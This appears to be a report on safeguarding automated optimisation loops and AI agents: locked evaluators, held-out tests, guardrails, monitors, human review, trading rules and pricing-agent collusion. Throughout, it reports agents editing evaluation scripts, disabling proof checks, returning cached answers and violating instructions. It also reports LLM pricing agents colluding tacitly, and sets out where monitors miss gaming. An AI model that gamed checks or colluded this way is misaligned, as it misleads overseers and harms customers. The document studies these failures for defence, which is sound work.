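Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave two small open language models three machine-learning tasks and let them edit any file, including the evaluation script. With each model, the agents changed that script in exactly half of their runs, although nobody had suggested it. The study used two versions of the agent, so the even split may mean that one version did all the tampering. Tampering never affected the result when the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the script outside the agent's workspace. Locking the evaluator made the typical run 25% to 31% longer.

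In scripted attacks, locking the evaluator prevented tampering, but training on the test data still worked every time. When the researchers instead blocked access to the test files and left the evaluator editable, tampering worked every time. They had to combine the two safeguards to stop both attacks.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared more protections. The researchers collected 456 runs from three public benchmarks, 314 of which involved gaming, and worked out which of the agents' tricks each protection would have made impossible.

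| Protection | Share of exploitable tasks it would have fixed |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the evaluator | 82% to 95%, for each of four kinds of weakness |
| Agent account without administrator rights | About half, for leaked answers and for tampering |
| Read-only task files | A third, for tampering |
| Blocked network access | 2% |
| Fresh environment for each trial, or limits on computing | None |

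The four kinds of weakness let an agent read hidden answers, alter the evaluator, add undeclared files or supply its own score. These figures come from past runs, and an agent blocked from one route might have tried another.

Isolation did not fix evaluators that count a crash as a pass or whose criteria are too weak, whatever form it took. In one task, an agent asked to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, submitted a file that switched off part of the check. A properly isolated evaluator gave it full marks. Counting a crash as a pass is easy to fix. In *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents search together, an evaluation that exceeds its time limit gets no score.

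*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, adds some simple precautions. It copies the marking criteria into the environment only after the agent has finished, stops any programs the agent left running, and takes the grade directly from the grader's output, so a forged results file has no effect.

Blocking the network did little to stop cheating in Zheng and colleagues' collection because most of the tricks didn't need network access. Narrow permissions matter more for damage outside the loop, such as the PocketOS deletion. Testing these limits before the run is worthwhile, because the Claude models that reached real companies were supposed to have no internet access. A fixed budget doesn't stop cheating either, but it limits the cost of a stuck loop and how much the loop can optimise against the metric.

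### During the run

A loop can use one score to guide the search and another, hidden from the agent, to select the winner. AIDE², which rewrites research agents, works this way, and its rewrites also held up on outside benchmarks. But the agent was not fully isolated from the evaluator. Srikanth and colleagues report that one task's hidden scoring script failed every test case if any single case failed, and that the final agent included a patch for this. The patch helped, but a loop that can repair its evaluator might also be able to weaken it. Another of the agent's additions, a rule against picking lucky high scores, never changed which solution it selected.

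*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) used a simulation to test how strict the selection of changes should be. Some changes improved results on both the development data and separate audit data, while others improved them on the development data but made them worse on the audit data. The simulation ran 5,000 searches of 20 steps each, and each accepted change became the starting point for the next.

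| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes that failed the two-dataset standard | Real improvements accepted | Final score on audit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better average on development data | 62% | 91% | 0.493 |
| Better average on both | 3% | 87% | 0.705 |
| Strict statistical tests on both | None seen | 19% to 25% | 0.641 to 0.657 |

The second dataset brought most of the benefit. The strict tests prevented the remaining errors but rejected so many real improvements that the final systems were worse. Guo designed the simulation so that the development score could be misleading, so the 62% does not predict how often this happens in real loops. But Hu and Tang saw a similar drawback in real loops. On one task, loops that used a conventional significance test produced final systems 7.4 and 12.3 percentage points worse than loops that kept anything with a better score.

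Having no threshold is risky too. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that checked each change on held-out questions but accepted any result that wasn't worse. In one run that started at 88% accuracy, it accepted five changes in a row. One corrected seven answers but made six correct answers wrong, and another corrected five and made five wrong. The final version was one percentage point better than the original on the held-out questions, although an earlier version had been nine points better.

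Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, found a related problem in a system that improves recommendations in a gaming app from the Chinese company NetEase. The system adopted a change if a single run raised the score by at least a fixed amount. A feature that would have measured the noise and raised this threshold to match was switched off. A lucky result could therefore become the baseline for every later experiment, a problem they call the "KEEP ratchet". They suggest that the system should hold a promising change until a repeat run confirms the gain. They haven't tested this, and they can't tell from their records how many of the adopted changes brought no real gain.

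The same system has guardrail metrics. They did block some high-scoring candidates, but too few records survive to show how often.

A guardrail protects only what somebody thought to measure. Amazon's researchers, for example, added a check on the size of their book clusters after the agent had exploited its absence. Small losses can also add up. NetEase's system compares each candidate with the current version, so if each change may lower a protected metric by 0.5%, 20 accepted changes could lower it by

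1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A second limit, measured from the original version, would prevent this.

The limits can also vary with the severity of the harm. *AgentX* (2026), a system from the video company Kuaishou, blocks experiments that cause severe deterioration, refers moderate cases to a person and, for the least important measurements, only monitors changes. This saves some good experiments that a strict veto would reject, as long as reviewers have time to look at them.

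Automatic reversal works well for rejected candidates. Undoing a change that the loop accepted weeks ago is harder, since later changes may depend on it. Reversal also can't prevent harm during the trial. *FIRE* (2026) evaluates protections for experiments connected to live systems. They have the same limit, since they contain failures but don't stop a candidate from misbehaving or triggering a hidden fault in another service.

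### After the run

The safest test after the search has ended uses new data, and only once. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), the agent submits one final system, and a grader in a separate container tests it once and returns no feedback. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) applies the same rule to models that predict the properties of molecules. The search can be unrestricted, but the researchers fix their selections before they open the final test.

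Guo measured what happens when the data used to test a candidate also helps to choose it. In simulations of candidates that did not meet the required standard, a candidate chosen in advance passed the test 0.05% of the time. When the test data helped to choose the best of 64 variants, the winner passed 3.8% of the time, about 73 times as often. Testing that winner on fresh data brought the rate back to 0.06%.

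The final test also has to be large enough to confirm the gain. In Hu and Tang's tasks, confirming a gain of a few percentage points would take a few hundred fresh items. Where results depend on chance, somebody should also rerun the winner with new seeds. Such reruns exposed two models' false progress in METR's speedrun test.

Neither step helps if the new test has the same flaw as the old one. For example, a help desk that counts repeat messages from new customers still isn't checking whether it solved their problems. Releasing the change to a small share of customers first can reveal problems that no earlier test looked for, if the company measures more than the original metric.

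*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes how to automate this:

1. The company gives the new version to a small group and compares it with a control group that keeps the old one.
2. A program continuously monitors measures such as crashes and how much people use the product.
3. If it finds no significant deterioration, it gives the change to more people.
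4. If it does find one, the rollout stops. Each rollout contains only one change, so the team knows what to blame.

The monitoring needs a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm about 19% of the time if the company checked it at ten evenly spaced points.

A staged rollout, which releases a change to a small group first, can easily miss rare harms. If a change causes a serious fault for one customer in 10,000, a first group of 10,000 customers has a 37% chance of containing no case. The rollout can also miss slow harms if it finishes before they appear.

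A company can program the system to restore the old version when a measure crosses a limit, but it should rehearse restoring the old version first. At Knight Capital, staff removed the new code during the crisis from seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running the faulty old feature as well.

### Optimising less hard

Another approach is to accept a lower score in exchange for less risk. The simplest version is early stopping, which ends the search when held-out results stop improving or after a set number of candidates.

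Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-*n* suggests that stopping early can keep most of the true gain. Half the pressure that produces the largest true gain produces three-quarters of that gain. If the peak came at 60,000 candidates, about 32 would give half the pressure and so three-quarters of the gain.

Early stopping loses any real improvements that come late. For example, Fable 5 made half of its progress on the speedrun after the first day. Early stopping can also fail when a single edit causes the damage, as in Gallego's GPU programs, because the earlier results give no warning. Checking held-out results after every accepted change would catch this, but those results then influence which version is selected, so the final test needs different data.

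A penalty for moving away from a trusted baseline works more gradually. The loop maximises

score − *λ* × distance,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For a language model, the distance is usually the KL divergence from its original behaviour. For a program, it could be the number of changed lines. Suppose one change gains 3 points by altering 10 lines and another gains 5 points by altering 400. With *λ* = 0.01, they score 2.9 and 1.0, so the loop prefers the smaller change.

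Keeping an agent close to the current design means giving up good designs that look very different from it. This safeguard also depends on how distance is measured, since an agent can break a timer by editing one line. Kwa and colleagues proved that even a penalty on KL divergence can fail when errors in the metric are heavy-tailed.

Quantilisers limit the risk in another way. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, introduced them in a paper for a 2016 conference. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, *q*.

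Suppose the help desk's staff might plausibly have written any of 1,000 sets of replies, all equally likely. One set scores highest only because it makes customers give up. The gains below assume that the other 999 sets' scores are accurate and normally distributed.

| Rule | Average gain from an honest choice, in standard deviations | Chance of choosing the harmful set |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any set at random | 0 | 0.1% |
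| Pick at random from the top 10% | 1.8 | 1% |
| Pick at random from the top 1% | 2.7 | 10% |
| Take the highest score | 3.2 | 100% |

With the top 10%, the company gives up almost half of the possible gain and cuts the risk from 100% to 1%. When the company samples from the top fraction *q*, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The expected harm therefore can't exceed 1/*q* times its original level, which is ten times for the top 10%. This limit holds even if the company doesn't know which replies are harmful.

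The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If an agent proposes the candidates and half of them game the metric, a limit of ten times that rate offers no protection. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and a loop makes the choice repeatedly. If each choice carries a 1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful choice in 100 independent rounds is 63%.

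*Embedded Agency* raises two further problems with quantilisers. Shrinking *q* seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds another agent, so it is a poor fit for loops that rewrite agents.

### Reading the agent's record

Some gaming will get past these protections, so another safeguard is to have a language model monitor each run by reading its record. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works using HackBench, a benchmark they published in October 2026. It contains 169 records of agents working on long machine-learning tasks, and the monitor has to identify the commands that are part of the gaming. The median record has 264 commands and over a million characters, and only one of those commands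 is part of the gaming.

The score combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really are offending, and recall is the share of offending commands that the monitor flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a record has one offending command and a monitor flags three commands, including the offending one, precision is 33%, recall is 100% and F1 is 50%. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a monitor can't get a high score by flagging everything.

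The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 of 64.9, with average precision of 69.7% and average recall of 72.6%. The F1 is lower than both because Li and colleagues calculated it for each record and then averaged the results. Six of the eight models had an F1 below 53. A monitor can still be useful without finding the exact command, since a person may only need to know which runs to examine.

In 128 of the 169 cases, the researchers had a language model insert the gaming into a real record and adjust the later output to match. Inserted gaming may be easier or harder to spot than gaming that occurs naturally. The other 41 cases occurred naturally, but GPT-5.6 Sol first picked out the candidates, so the benchmark leaves out any gaming that this model missed.

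HackBench also contains no honest runs, so it can't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent. Zheng and colleagues' system, which also logs events outside the agent's transcript, wrongly flagged the agent in 3 of 50 honest runs on tasks with an exploitable weakness, and in none of 34 on safe tasks. It gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right in 96% of those. A detector given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was 36% accurate.

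When cheating is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it flags few honest runs. Suppose 24 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, close to the rate in Anthropic's August study. A monitor that caught all 24 but wrongly flagged 6% of the honest runs would raise about 59 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

### Honest errors, gaming and the wrong metric

Instructions that forbid cheating have had mixed results, and practical caps on submissions did little in Anthropic's April study. The other safeguards deal with different problems:

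| Safeguard | Honest error | Gaming | Wrong metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked evaluator | No | Stops tampering | No |
| Threshold above the noise, replication | Yes | Exposes lucky reruns | No |
| Hidden selection score, fresh final test | Yes | Yes, unless the trick works there too | No |
| Guardrail metrics | Partly | Partly | Only for harms that someone listed |
| Staged release | Yes, if the harm appears quickly | Partly | Only if it measures something closer to the goal |
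| Monitor that reads the record | Rarely | Partly | No |
| Early stopping, penalties, quantilisers | Partly | Partly | Limits the damage |

Suppose the help desk's discouraging replies were put through all these safeguards. The agent hasn't touched the evaluator or broken a rule. Repeat messages drop on every rerun, and also among new customers, because they give up too. A staged release that monitors only repeat messages would send the replies to everyone. To find the problem, the company would have to phone some customers and ask whether it had helped them.

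## What can human supervisors still do?

One person would need a few hours to phone a sample of the help desk's customers, but could need days to read the full record of what the agent did to produce its replies.

### How long does it take to review one night?

Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments overnight and one person has to check them. The time depends mostly on what that person reads. The estimates below rest on five assumptions:

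- The supervisor reads 240 words, or about 1,440 characters, a minute. This is an ordinary speed for prose and a generous one for code and logs.
- Each command and its output take up about 4,000 characters. This is the ratio in the median HackBench record from Li and colleagues, with its 264 commands and about 1.06 million characters.
- Each experiment takes five commands, for example to edit the file, start the run and read the score.
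- Checking one change properly takes 10.8 minutes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people spent this long on a small programming task when they caught a hidden fault in an agent's code. When they missed the fault, they spent 5.8 minutes.
- The loop keeps 18 changes in 100, as in Karpathy's early plot.

| What the supervisor reads | Time for 100 experiments |
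|---|---|
| The log of scores, at 15 seconds an entry | 25 minutes |
| The 18 changes that the loop kept | 3.2 hours |
| All 100 changes | 18 hours |
| Every command and its output | 23 hours |

The last figure is roughly right for short experiments like autoresearch's. If each experiment were a research task as long as the median HackBench record, reading the records of all 100 would take about 1,230 hours, or seven months of full-time work. The agent's own writing can also take a long time to read. In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, a 2026 case study, an agent produced 305,000 tokens in one campaign to speed up one program. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 16 hours of reading.

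One person can review one loop in a morning by reading the log, the kept changes and a small sample of the rest, but reading the kept changes from ten loops would take 32 hours. This review also misses any damage an agent does during a trial that the loop discards, so the limits on the agent's access have to prevent that damage.

Supervisors can't realistically approve every step an agent takes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision; people on the loop, who step in when something looks wrong; and people over the loop, who set objectives and review overall results. It says that approving each action of an agent on a long task is "impossible by construction". Karpathy tells users of autoresearch to "disable all permissions" before they start, presumably so that the agent doesn't stop to ask for approval. He also confines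 the agent to one file, partly to keep its changes reviewable.

### Choosing the metric

Human judgement is most useful in four places: choosing the metric, setting the limits, approving release and auditing outcomes.

Human supervisors can notice that a score leaves out something important, which a loop cannot do because it compares candidates by their scores. Amazon's researchers noticed such an omission when they saw clusters that contained a single book. Wen and colleagues think that designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, replacing proposing and testing ideas.

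Li and colleagues tested how well an agent designs an evaluation with different amounts of human help. In their system, AutoBenchmark, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 builds a benchmark for AI research agents and revises it over ten rounds. In each round, several models attempt the benchmark's ten tasks, and Muse Spark also judges whether the tasks are valid, correct, feasible and useful.

Lower scores are better here, because a benchmark doesn't show which models are better if they all get nearly full marks. But a broken or impossible task also produces low scores, so a version counts only if the judge finds no fault in it.

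The agent received either no direction, one sentence about what to test, or a detailed specification and a selected set of sources. With direction, it built two benchmarks. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. The table gives the scores of two models that took no part in the agent's search.

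| Benchmark and direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed direction | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed direction | 52 | 84.4 |

Muse Spark's own score was 90 with no direction. On Rebuttal Bench it was 84.4 with one sentence of direction and 43.5 with detailed direction. Detailed direction helped greatly, while a single sentence usually helped little. Opus 5 is a partial exception. One sentence lowered its score on Rebuttal Bench by 15 points, and even the detailed version of Graveyard Bench was fairly easy for it.

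The evidence is thin. The undirected result is a single run, which serves as the baseline for both benchmarks, and each score averages ten tasks that the model tried once each. The undirected agent also chose its own subject, and the detailed direction came with better sources, so the experiment can't show how much the instructions themselves contributed.

Human direction also helped during a search. Work on a third benchmark had stalled after five rounds, so the researchers continued it in two versions and gave one of them three instructions, one of which was to set tasks that take several hours. Nemotron eventually scored 48.8 on the version with instructions and 83.8 on the other. Li and colleagues expect the need for such help to change as models improve.

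### Limits, release and audits

Someone also has to decide what the agent may change, how much it may spend and which measurements must not get worse. A person can recognise a result that is too good to be true, whereas an automated loop records it as its best score. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents reported programs that ran more than 1,000 times as fast as before. The benchmark reused the same inputs, so the programs could return stored answers instead of computing them. The researchers then required agents to report speeds with and without stored results separately.

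People are much worse at predicting such tricks. Wen and colleagues tried to close the loopholes they found, but their agents kept finding others. Nobody can list every trick in advance, so limiting what an agent can reach is safer than forbidding specific tricks.

Before release, a person can judge whether a change fits the rest of the system and whether anyone will be able to maintain it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Some changes didn't fix the problem, some broke other code and some were badly written.

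That adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, so current agents would probably do better.

After release, an auditor can look for harms that nobody thought to measure, such as customers giving up. Like staged releases, audits of a random sample can miss rare faults. An auditor who checks 20 cases has an 88% chance of seeing a fault that affects 10% of all cases, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects 1%. Auditors can also read a few complete records. When researchers did this for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they found that agents had violated their instructions.

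### Why reviewers miss faults

All of this depends on people looking critically at the machine's output, which they often don't do. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that it is wrong.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended release, in ways that increased detention and racial disparities. Explaining an algorithm's output can worsen people's decisions, because they may trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

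The second flaw follows from the first. A human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and then takes the blame when it fails, even though senior officials chose it. Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to show that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval.

Dissanayake and colleagues found similar problems among people checking a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants did six short programming tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied checks missed, and the researchers had warned everyone that passing those checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

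In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers went beyond the compulsory test, but often they just reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault immediately, but the reviewer had to think of it.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. The rise suggests that reviewers benefit from finding out what they missed, though practice may explain some of it. Expertise also seemed to help, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%.

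These were low-stakes exercises, and professionals may do better at their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did realistic tasks from their own field. Most of the studies that found clear bias used online workers with no stake in the answer.

### When review improves the result

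Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report a much better outcome in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They had 66 law students check real files from a Los Angeles court for debt cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. Some students worked alone, and others had an AI assistant that gave a verdict on each of seven legal requirements and quoted the passages behind it.

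Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than students without it. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The assistant alone scored higher than the unaided students on all seven, so the AI accounted for much of the gain.

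The task suited human review unusually well. Each question had a yes-or-no answer, and a student could check a quoted date much faster than they could find it in about 55 pages. An optimisation loop could give its supervisor similarly checkable evidence for each change it keeps: the edited lines, the repeated scores and the guardrail measurements, each linked to the original output. This would help the supervisor catch errors in the record, but not a metric that measures the wrong thing.

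### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select applicants. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or override that output;
- stop the system.

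Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that somebody be able to override the system's decisions, but it doesn't require a person to be present at each one. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to trained, competent people with enough authority.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias is weak. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of this bias, but awareness may not prevent it. Green cites evidence that it persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

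An overseer can still meet these requirements if the search is fast but the release is not. Hundreds of trials on past data affect nobody, and a person can study the winner before release. A loop that runs 12 experiments an hour and keeps 18% of its changes produces about two changes an hour to review, which together take about 23 minutes. One person could keep up with two such loops during working hours, but not overnight.

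The requirements seem impossible to meet in substance if the loop deploys every change directly to a live high-risk system. The overseer's understanding would be out of date after the first unread change. They could still press a stop button, but would have little basis for deciding when. Overriding a decision achieves little once its effects are irreversible. A company could instead let the search run at full speed, release changes only as fast as people can review them, and hold back individual decisions that would be hard to undo.

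### Should other AI systems do the supervising?

Human supervisors can also give more of the supervision to AI systems, which can read a million characters in minutes. AutoBenchmark's judge caught faults that the scores couldn't reveal, such as answers left in files that the models could read. On Rebuttal Bench, it rejected the version with the lowest score so far because the tasks weren't feasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and later got a lower score with no faults found.

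AI reviewers may also be about as good as people at some of this work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments a person ran with a team of AI agents. By checking others' work, the lead agent caught 18%, 25% and 22% of the errors the team corrected, and the person caught 18%, 8% and 18%. But the lead agent also introduced the most errors. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), an AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human experts on 28 of 40 data analyses. The experts often disagreed with one another, so human review is an imperfect standard too.

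The main objection to AI supervisors is that they may share the agent's blind spots. Muse Spark built the AutoBenchmark tasks, attempted them and judged them, so a misunderstanding could carry through all three stages. Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning would have misled Anthropic's monitor too, and even the best monitor on HackBench missed many offending commands. A supervisor's approval is also another proxy, so agents can learn to win it without doing the task properly.

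People may gradually lose the ability to notice such failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. Wen and colleagues still find it much quicker to understand their agents' ideas than to invent them, but they expect agents that optimise only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify.

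These objections don't rule out AI supervisors, since people can't read every record, but they do mean that people have to test the AI supervisors. A company can plant known faults and count how many the AI supervisor finds. It can also have someone read a random sample of the runs that the AI supervisor passed, because a person who reads only the flagged runs will never see what it missed.

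## What oversight do financial markets, pricing and online platforms need?

A trading firm sees its profit change from second to second, an online shop can test a new price within hours, and a social media platform counts clicks as they happen, so optimisation loops are easy to run in these sectors. But the metric normally covers only the company's own results. If a trading program sets off a crash, other investors lose money too. If two shops' agents push prices up, both shops' metrics improve while their customers pay more. A company can do this kind of harm even with a locked evaluator and honestly run held-out tests, so some of the oversight has to come from outside the company.

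### Trading limits that work for any strategy

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders before they reach the exchange if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

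With limited exceptions, these controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". This serves the same purpose as locking the evaluator, because a customer's agent can rewrite its strategy every minute but can't raise the limit. The limit blocks a bad order whatever caused it, which Knight Capital's position limit couldn't do. *Market Access Rule*, part of a 2026 report by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, still lists firms without reasonable pre-trade limits.

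Each broker's limits cover only the orders that pass through that broker. The sale that helped start the flash crash was worth $4.1 billion. Ten firms could put similar pressure on the market by selling $410 million each at the same moment, even if each stayed within its limits.

Market-wide halts interrupt trading programs that are reacting to one another and give people time to find out what is happening. For most of the trading day, US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Halts can't prevent the initial fall or stop slow harm, such as that caused by a strategy that misleads other traders with orders meant to be cancelled.

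The EU also regulates how firms develop and supervise their algorithms. The rules are in RTS 6, a set of technical standards under the financial markets law MiFID II:

- Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test it, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release.
- While the algorithm trades, the firm must monitor it in real time. It also needs a kill switch, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) defines as the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately.
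- Every year, the firm must assess its systems and controls, test them under stress and fix any weaknesses. Senior management must approve the report.

A kill switch cancels only orders that haven't gone through. At Knight's rate of 1,500 trades a second, if a supervisor took one minute to press the switch, the firm would already have made 90,000 unwanted trades.

### When do small changes need a new test?

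RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but EU regulators have begun to explain how it applies. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors (ESMA, 2026). *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, says firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. Compliance staff should understand how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, and firms should consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set order limits. Where possible, they should write the strictest limits into the code.

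The most important part for optimisation loops is that firms must retest after a material change, which the briefing defines as "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the system. It adds that a series of small changes can together amount to a material one.

For example, if an agent makes a strategy's positions 1% larger every trading day, after a year of 250 trading days they are

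1.01²⁵⁰ ≈ 12

times as large. As with guardrail metrics, comparing each version only with the previous one would miss this.

The definition is hard to apply to a loop, because an agent's changes are meant to alter behaviour. Read literally, it would require a full test every day, but a loose reading might let a firm wait until the annual review. As a workable compromise, the firm could run quick automatic tests on every change and compare the results with those of the last fully tested version. If positions, order rates or simulated losses differed by more than a fixed amount, the firm would stop releasing changes until it had done a full test.

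Firms also need to record every change to the metric and who approved it. Switching from profit to profit minus a penalty for risk could alter a strategy more than hundreds of edits to its code. FINRA, a US regulator, warns in its 2026 report that a badly designed reward could lead an AI agent to optimise decisions in ways that harm investors or markets.

No firm can test how its agent will interact with agents whose code it can't see. An exchange or regulator could do this by running several firms' agents together in a simulation of a stressed market. Pre-trade limits and annual self-assessments don't test these interactions. The AI Act doesn't require such a test either, since it doesn't currently class trading systems as high-risk.

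### Can pricing agents collude without an agreement?

Competing sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to punish a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs could discover it by trial and error.

The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. In the main experiment, two sellers each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each had charged. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 15 possible actions in each, so every table had 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated the entry it had just used:

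new value = (1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate, *α*, sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and *δ* sets how much weight future profit gets. At first the programs chose prices at random, then they gradually relied more on their tables. They couldn't communicate, and nobody programmed them to collude.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by

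profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0% means full competition, and a gain of 100% means that the two sellers together earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across the learning settings tested.

There is strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude, at least in this simulated market. High prices alone wouldn't show this, because they could also mean that the programs had failed to learn. But when the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. When the researchers reduced *δ* from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%. Programs with no memory, which couldn't punish a rival, also made only small gains.

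The main objection is that real sellers don't work like this. At a middle setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. The shop could train the program in a simulator first, but the program would then learn to deal with a simulated rival rather than a real one. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced learning programs reached collusive prices much faster in some runs, which partly answers the objection about speed.

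### Language models as shopkeepers

Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or say that the rival was a computer.

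The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, but how much more depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. The researchers ran two versions 21 times each. Prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, when the instructions repeated that the agent should protect profits than when they included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales volume.

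The agents' notes help to explain why. The researchers reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had originally, so the aim of avoiding a price war was part of the cause.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first set of instructions, and it still priced above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which is a profit gain of 43% on Calvano and colleagues' scale. The Q-learning programs achieved a much higher gain, but they took hundreds of thousands of rounds, while GPT-5.2 took 300.

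Both experiments used simple markets with very similar sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and told some agents to care about long-run profit and others only about immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
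| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion looks fragile in markets with many different sellers, but two or three similar sellers could still collude. Using a larger model against a smaller one made almost no difference to the final price. The larger model tended to lead.

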